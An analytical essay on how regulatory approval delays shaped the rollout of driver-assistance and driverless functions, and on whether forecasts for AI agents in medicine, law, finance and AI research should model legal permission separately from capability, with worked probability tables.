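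Five functions are too few to support a model with several explanatory variables, such as the company's size, the level of automation and the type of road. With only five rows, a Cox model like the one Danzon and colleagues fitted to more than a thousand drug launches would find patterns that are due to chance. Adding drugs to the driving data would add rows but not make the data more relevant. It is better to keep the estimate simple and show how much it changes when the data change. These lags may also be too long for a second entrant, because the first product of a new kind may spend longer in review than those that follow, as Stern found for medical devices.

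### Matched comparisons

The launch-date model needs the date on which the maker was ready, which makers rarely publish. A matched comparison avoids this problem by following one maker's product through several markets. Engineering delays affect every market, so differences in timing between markets are better evidence of the effect of their rules.

Autopilot's first release is the cleanest comparison, because Tesla had one software version ready for several regulators in the same month. Korosec's *Elon Musk* (2015) reports that Musk was waiting for approval in Europe and Asia on 18 October 2015 and had it everywhere except Japan five days later. Tesla's readiness therefore cannot explain why Japanese owners waited longer than Dutch ones.

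For hands-off motorway driving, the estimated lag depends heavily on whether we compare the same company's product in both countries. Britain's lag is 67 months measured from GM's launch of Super Cruise, but less than 24 measured from Ford's American launch of BlueCruise. The other 43 months or more passed before Ford had a product on sale anywhere, so Britain's approval process can't have directly caused that part of the lag. British regulators may still have influenced GM, which sold Super Cruise in America throughout that period.

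BMW's Highway Assistant was already in use in the United States and Canada when Germany granted it an exemption, according to IAA Mobility's *Hands off the wheel*. Many other European countries had to wait for an approval under Regulation 171, which BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic* (2025) announced on 30 October 2025, about two to three years after the German launch. That gap is a rough estimate of the extra delay when a country waits for a rule while a neighbour grants an exemption. The estimate is probably high, because the 2025 approval covered a newer generation of the system in a different car, and BMW could have sought exemptions in more countries.

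Adding a third market that doesn't require approval before launch improves the comparison further. Suppose a maker launches in the United States, five months later in Canada and 23 months later in Sweden. Canada also relies on self-certification, so its five-month lag approximates the ordinary delay of entering another country. Swedish approval can explain at most the remaining 18 months, and the maker may have needed some of that time to adapt the software to European roads.

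### Leaving out one case at a time

A leave-one-out test repeats the estimate with each case removed in turn. If the estimate changes a lot, it depends heavily on the removed case. The test below uses one European market for each of the five functions. The first results column measures lag from the first offer anywhere. The second measures it from the same maker's first general sale, which gives lags of zero for Level 3, 24 months (the upper limit) for hands-off driving and 40.5 months for Tesla's supervised system. When exactly half the functions are still waiting over a range of months, the median is the midpoint of that range.

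| Function left out | Median from first offer anywhere | Median from same maker's general sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 24 |
| Hands-on motorway steering | 66.5 | 32 |
| Level 3 in traffic jams | 66.5 | 32 |
| Hands-off motorway driving | 40 | 20 |
| Supervised driving on most roads | 40.5 | 12 |
| Driverless taxi | 40 | 12 |

The median ranges from 12 to 66.5 months, and no single case accounts for this spread. Removing any one of the three slow functions shortens the median by about two years in the first column and by four to twelve months in the second.

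The second column is closer to the delay that approval itself causes for a maker with a finished product. The first is the better guide to when Europeans will get a function that has just appeared elsewhere, because it includes the time other makers need to catch up and the years in which nobody applies. Neither column is enough to determine the next function's lag. Autopilot's two-week lag came before the European Commission's 2018 decision closed the route that RDW had used, so a function without a rule is unlikely to be approved that quickly again.

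Individual lags vary more than their median does. If the next function resembled these five, it would have a one-in-six chance of waiting longer than all of them. The driverless taxi's wait in Germany has no end date yet. A forecaster can defend a central estimate anywhere from 1 to 5.5 years, with perhaps a one-in-six probability of a wait longer than any on record.

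## Whether forecasts for AI agents should treat approval separately

Most forecasts about AI agents predict what the software will be able to do. Some also require that the public can buy it, but few cover whether the law will let it do the job. Leaving out the law does no harm for office work that needs nobody's permission, but it can change the forecast a lot for work that a law reserves to licensed people or approved products. With plausible figures, an 80% chance that an agent can do such a job by the end of 2029 becomes a 43% chance that anyone may lawfully sell it for that job.

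### What current forecasts measure

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, such as 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. Most of the tasks METR uses are software work.

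*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% reliability on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and it doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Time horizons measure only capability, and with wide margins of error. In January, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. It also found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking than for software tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore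 much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models also do worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Agents can succeed much less often in a company's daily work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated METR's time horizons from a broader index of benchmark scores and got 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models as of 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for research tasks inside the company, which works out at about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which works out at about 9 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours are not a METR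 measurement and because staff sometimes give an agent a task that nobody could finish. But OpenAI's researchers don't need a regulator's approval to use OpenAI's agents, so approval can't explain any of the gap.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) comes closer to paid work by giving agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in November 2026. The index still measures capability. Its projects include architecture, and drawings that match an architect's may still need a registered architect's signature before anyone can build from them.

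Expert panels forecast AI performance across whole occupations. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

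Because this forecast requires a system to be "commercially available," it combines capability with the maker's decision to sell, but it leaves out the laws governing each occupation. If a laboratory built a system that could outperform professionals but kept it for its own staff, the milestone would remain unmet. Once on sale, the system would count even if no court let it argue a case, because the definition does not require permission to do the work.

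Other forecasters choose definitions that don't depend on legal approval. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). This definition concerns use, but only within one company, which needs no one else's agreement. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compares researchers' dates for when most purely cognitive work will be "automatable", which concerns capability.

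Economic models that predict the use of automation usually have no term for whether the law permits it. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplies three estimates for the United States. AI could affect about 20% of work tasks, 23% of those would be profitable to automate within ten years, and automating them would cut their cost by about 14.4%. The product, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, is a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. The 23% would still include profitable tasks that the law reserves for humans.

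| Forecast or measure | What has to happen | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | An agent completes a software task of a given length | Capability |
| Remote Labor Index | An agent's project matches a paid professional's | Capability |
| AI Futures Project's coding milestone | A laboratory values AI coding above its engineers | Use inside a laboratory |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Experts agree that a system on sale can beat professionals | Capability and release, mixed |
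| Acemoglu's model | Firms automate the tasks that pay | Use, with no legal limit |

### The case for a separate term

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for keeping these events apart. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes three stages that move at different speeds: progress in AI methods, the development of products, and people's decisions to use those products. Narayanan's slides of the same title use benchmarks as evidence for methods, trials with professionals for products, and surveys and economic statistics for adoption.

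Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow in high-risk work. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. They say regulators often enforce such caution, as the FDA does for medical devices.

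This is better evidence for a slow-adoption term than for an approval term. A list of old-fashioned tools doesn't show which ones a law held back and which ones buyers were wary of. The essay's figures for ordinary work suggest that habit matters a lot. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, and almost none of that use needed a permit, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

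A more practical reason is that capability and permission depend on different evidence. In the April survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A surprise like that is a good reason to move a capability date earlier, but it isn't evidence about how long the FDA takes to review a device. A forecaster with a single date for "AI doctors" would probably move it earlier anyway.

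The same question comes up in research on explosive growth, the idea that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine objections to this idea, including regulation. It judges most of them unlikely to be decisive but leaves the strength of the regulatory response as one of the main open questions. A growth model that treats a task as automated once a machine can do it cheaply cannot represent that response.

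Regulation would have to be broad and lasting to prevent explosive growth altogether, since countries that allowed the technology would pull ahead of those that didn't. Much more limited regulation can delay one service in one country by three years, and most forecast questions concern effects on that scale.

AI as Normal Technology, the two authors' website, extends the argument to AI that improves itself, because it holds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* again lists regulation among the steps between a new capability and its economic effect, alongside building products and reorganising work. The claim about deployment is weakest for AI research, where the developer is also the user.

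### The case against

Most software agents don't need regulatory approval. A company that wants an agent to write code, answer customers or reconcile accounts can start today, much as American drivers received Autopilot by software download. For such work, the approval delay in a forecast would be zero, and adding the delay that driverless taxis face would make the forecast far too late.

Existing approval requirements also may not apply to general-purpose models. A carmaker needs approval for a driving function because it comes with the car, whereas one AI model can draft a contract, read a scan and plan a trial. A doctor who asks a general assistant for a second opinion doesn't have to wait for a medical device to be approved. The legal category often depends on what the maker says the product is for, so the same software may need approval under one description but not another.

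The missed forecasts for self-driving cars also give some reason not to treat approval separately. Companies often blamed pending approval for delays they had mostly caused themselves, and a forecaster who adds a separate term for legal approval may be repeating that excuse.

A separate approval term can also introduce errors. The record of past driving functions supports a typical lag anywhere from one to five and a half years, a range too wide to improve a forecast much. Each added step multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a forecaster who splits an event into six steps and is slightly too cautious about each will get a probability that is far too low.

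These are good reasons to leave out the approval term by default, but they don't apply where a law requires an authority's approval. In driving, the law sometimes came before the working product and sometimes after it, so it makes sense to check whether approval is required and estimate a lag only if it is.

### AI research, medicine, law and finance

AI research inside the laboratories is the clearest case of work that needs no approval. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. The estimate is uncertain, and outsiders can't check it properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D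 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Whatever the true figure, no authority had to approve the use. Developers of the most advanced models face new rules, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, which METR staff have summarised. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need a licence to use a model in their own research. A forecaster who assumed that regulation slows AI in every sector would underestimate its speed in the one where a mistake matters most.

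In medicine, approval can delay software that diagnoses or treats. The FDA clears AI devices within months if they resemble earlier ones, but devices that are the first of their kind wait longer, and an agent that decides on treatment without a doctor would be one of these. An agent that drafts letters or arranges appointments usually needs no clearance, so a single estimate of the delay would not fit all AI in medicine.

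In law, whether an AI agent needs approval depends on who is responsible for the work. Many jurisdictions let only qualified people give certain kinds of legal advice or appear in court. A lawyer may still use an agent for research and drafting because the lawyer remains responsible, as the driver does in a Level 2 car. A company that sells legal advice directly to the public may need a licence or a responsible lawyer. In May 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts, on the basis that named solicitors remain accountable for the system's output.

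Test results can overstate or understate an AI system's capability. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that exams reward recalling facts, which language models do well, and that a legal filing has no single correct answer. If they are right, AI becomes capable of legal work later than the exam result suggests, and a forecast that adds a legal delay to the exam date would start counting too early.

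Finance mostly regulates the firm and its conduct, so an authorised bank can give its analysts an AI agent without having each agent certified. Regulators also add limits after something goes wrong. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Credit decisions about individuals are the main exception in Europe, because the EU's AI Act classes software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, according to the leasing industry's European federation (Leaseurope, 2026).

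### The AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems have moved. They would have started to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days earlier (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). Two dates now matter:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the fields.
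- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the AI Act's technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that were to assess compliance. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which stayed on sale without having to meet them. Missing rules had the opposite effect on cars. Because Regulation 79 had no tests for hands-off steering, makers couldn't get ordinary approval to sell it. A forecaster who assumed that late standards would delay the deployment of AI systems would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

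The high-risk rules also require less outside approval than their name suggests. Providers of most stand-alone systems check their own compliance, which is close to American self-certification. AI in a product can need an outside assessor, but the amending law makes clear that this isn't automatic, since some makers can rely on published standards instead. The law also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude functions that serve only convenience, user assistance or performance, and the provider determines the intended purpose. Where outside assessors are necessary, the number available may matter. Assessors already designated under product law may, under certain conditions, examine high-risk AI for 18 months from July 2026. That period ends about six months before the product rules begin, so they need a new designation before those rules take effect.

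The compliance dates give companies a reason to launch stand-alone agents early. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the original Act, most such systems come under the high-risk rules only after a significant change in design. A hiring agent sold in 2027 could therefore avoid duties that one launched in 2028 would face, although agents change so often that the advantage may not last. The EU has already postponed the date once, so forecasting questions that depend on it should allow for another delay.

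### Laboratories' own release decisions

Some of the most important approval gates in 2026 were not required by law. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. METR had published its time horizon for the preview a month earlier, so a forecasting question about benchmarks could resolve before the public could buy a model of that class. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

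A company's own release gate differs from legal approval in ways that affect forecasts. The company can open or close it in a day, without an application, a deadline or an appeal, so forecasters have no procedure from which to estimate a waiting time. The gate usually applies worldwide, unlike a type approval. It binds only that company, which can still use the model itself, so a model withheld from customers can already be speeding up the laboratory's research.

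Competition limits how long a laboratory can delay public access to a capability by withholding it. The public waits until the first laboratory releases the capability or a competitor catches up and releases its own, whichever comes first. If one laboratory withholds a capability for 12 months, but a rival matches it after four months and releases its version two months later, the public waits six months. This limit does not apply when a legal approval rule covers every seller, or when the leading companies all hold back together.

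Secrecy makes private approval gates hard to record. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's study to withhold information that could help other developers. That is an understandable commercial reason, but the redactions hide the date a capability was reached, so forecasts that start from public models will put that date too late.

### Combining the two probabilities

Suppose a forecaster is considering an agent for a job that requires approval. The forecaster gives a 30% chance that the agent will be capable of the job by the end of 2027, 30% that it will become capable during 2028, 20% during 2029, and 20% later or never. The lag from capability to lawful sale has a 20% chance of being 0 years, 30% of being 1 year, 30% of being 2 years, and 20% of being at least 3 years. To estimate the chance of lawful sale by the end of 2029, the forecaster counts only the lags that would end by then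 for each arrival date.

| Capability arrives | Probability | Lags that fit | Probability of such a lag | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 30% | 0, 1 or 2 years | 80% | 24% |
| 2028 | 30% | 0 or 1 year | 50% | 15% |
| 2029 | 20% | 0 years | 20% | 4% |
| Later or never | 20% | None | 0% | 0% |

Capability by the end of 2029 is 80% likely, and lawful sale by then is 43% likely (24% + 15% + 4%). The same method gives 21% for lawful sale by the end of 2028 and 6% by the end of 2027.

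Of the 57% chance that the agent is not lawfully on sale by the end of 2029, 20 points come from the agent not being good enough and 37 from waiting for permission, so permission is almost twice as likely to be the reason. A reader given only the 43% chance of lawful sale can't see this split or tell what to watch. Even certainty that the agent will be capable by the end of 2027 would raise the chance of lawful sale only to 80%.

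The calculation assumes that the lag doesn't depend on the capability. But a working product can lead governments to act faster, because companies lobby and patients or customers ask why they can't have it. It can also lead governments to impose new restrictions, particularly after an accident.

| Reaction to the capability | Lag of 0, 1, 2 and at least 3 years | Lawful sale by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
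| None | 20, 30, 30, 20% | 43% |
| It speeds up rule-making | 35, 35, 20, 10% | 55% |
| It provokes new restrictions | 10, 20, 30, 40% | 29% |

A forecaster who considers the two reactions equally likely gets 42%, almost the original answer. But learning which reaction will happen would move the forecast about 13 points up or down, so it's worth more attention than slightly improving the capability estimate.

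The reaction may also depend on when the capability arrives. Suppose a capability that arrives in 2027 surprises legislators and they restrict it, but by 2029 they have written workable rules. Using the restrictive lags for 2027, the original lags for 2028 and the fast lags for 2029 gives 18 + 15 + 7 = 40%. Swapping the lags for 2027 and 2029 gives 27 + 15 + 2 = 44%. In this example, the timing of the reaction matters much less than its direction.

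Authorities can also suspend a permission after it takes effect, as California did with Cruise's robotaxis. If there is a 10% chance that an agent launched by 31 December 2029 is under suspension on that date, the chance that it is on sale *on* that date falls to about 39%, while the chance that it went on sale *by* then stays at 43%.

A laboratory can also lengthen the wait by withholding its agent. If it does so for a full extra year in a quarter of cases, the 2029 figure for those cases falls from 43% to 21%, the figure that otherwise applied to 2028. The total becomes 0.75 × 43% + 0.25 × 21% = 37.5%. This is slightly too low if the regulator can review the product while the laboratory is withholding it.

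The method needs an estimate of capability alone, so it fails if the 80% already includes part of the lag. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel asked about a commercially available system, so a probability taken from it already includes the maker's release decision. Adding a private delay to that probability would count the same wait twice.

### Which work needs the term, and how to word the questions

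| Work | Who has to agree first | Separate approval term |
|---|---|---|
| AI research in laboratories, coding, most office work | Nobody outside the company | No |
| Legal work under a lawyer's responsibility | Nobody, though professional duties apply | No |
| Legal services sold directly to the public | Often a professional regulator | Yes |
| Hiring, education and credit scoring in the EU | Usually nobody, but the provider must assess itself from 2 December 2027 | A short one, for compliance work |
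| Diagnosis or treatment without a doctor | A medical regulator or designated assessor | Yes |
| Driverless vehicles | A vehicle authority in most markets, and often a state or city | Yes |

Many jobs fall into more than one row. If 60% of a job's work needs no approval and 40% does, the expected share of the work that an agent can feasibly and lawfully do at the end of 2029 is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 43 = 65%, using the figures above. That share is more useful to an employer than the probability that "AI can do the job".

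A few rules would make questions about agents easier to answer and to learn from:

1. Name one event. An agent can pass a test, go on sale, become lawful for a purpose or come into wide use, and these may happen years apart.
2. Name the country and the permission. "Approved" could mean an FDA clearance, a provisional exemption in one EU state or a provider's own declaration.
3. Say who is responsible for the result. An agent whose work a professional must check is a different product from one that acts alone, as the Tesla employee in the passenger seat in Austin showed.
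4. Decide whether limited previews and internal use count. Under a loose wording, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available in April 2026, and under a strict one it wasn't.
5. Write "by" or "on" a date deliberately, and say what a suspension or a postponed law does to the answer.
6. Where a gate exists, ask about capability first, then about permission on the condition that the capability has arrived.

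The question "Will AI agents treat patients by 2030?" breaks most of these rules. Three separate questions would be better. The first is whether, by 31 December 2029, a published trial with at least 1,000 patients will find an AI system at least as good as general practitioners at diagnosis and choice of treatment. The second is whether, if such a trial appears, the FDA will within two years authorise a system that prescribes without a doctor's confirmation. The third is how many American patients received such a prescription in the year after authorisation. A no to the first would suggest that the technology was the obstacle. A no to the second would suggest that it was mostly the review or a maker that never applied, and a small number for the third would suggest price, trust or habit.
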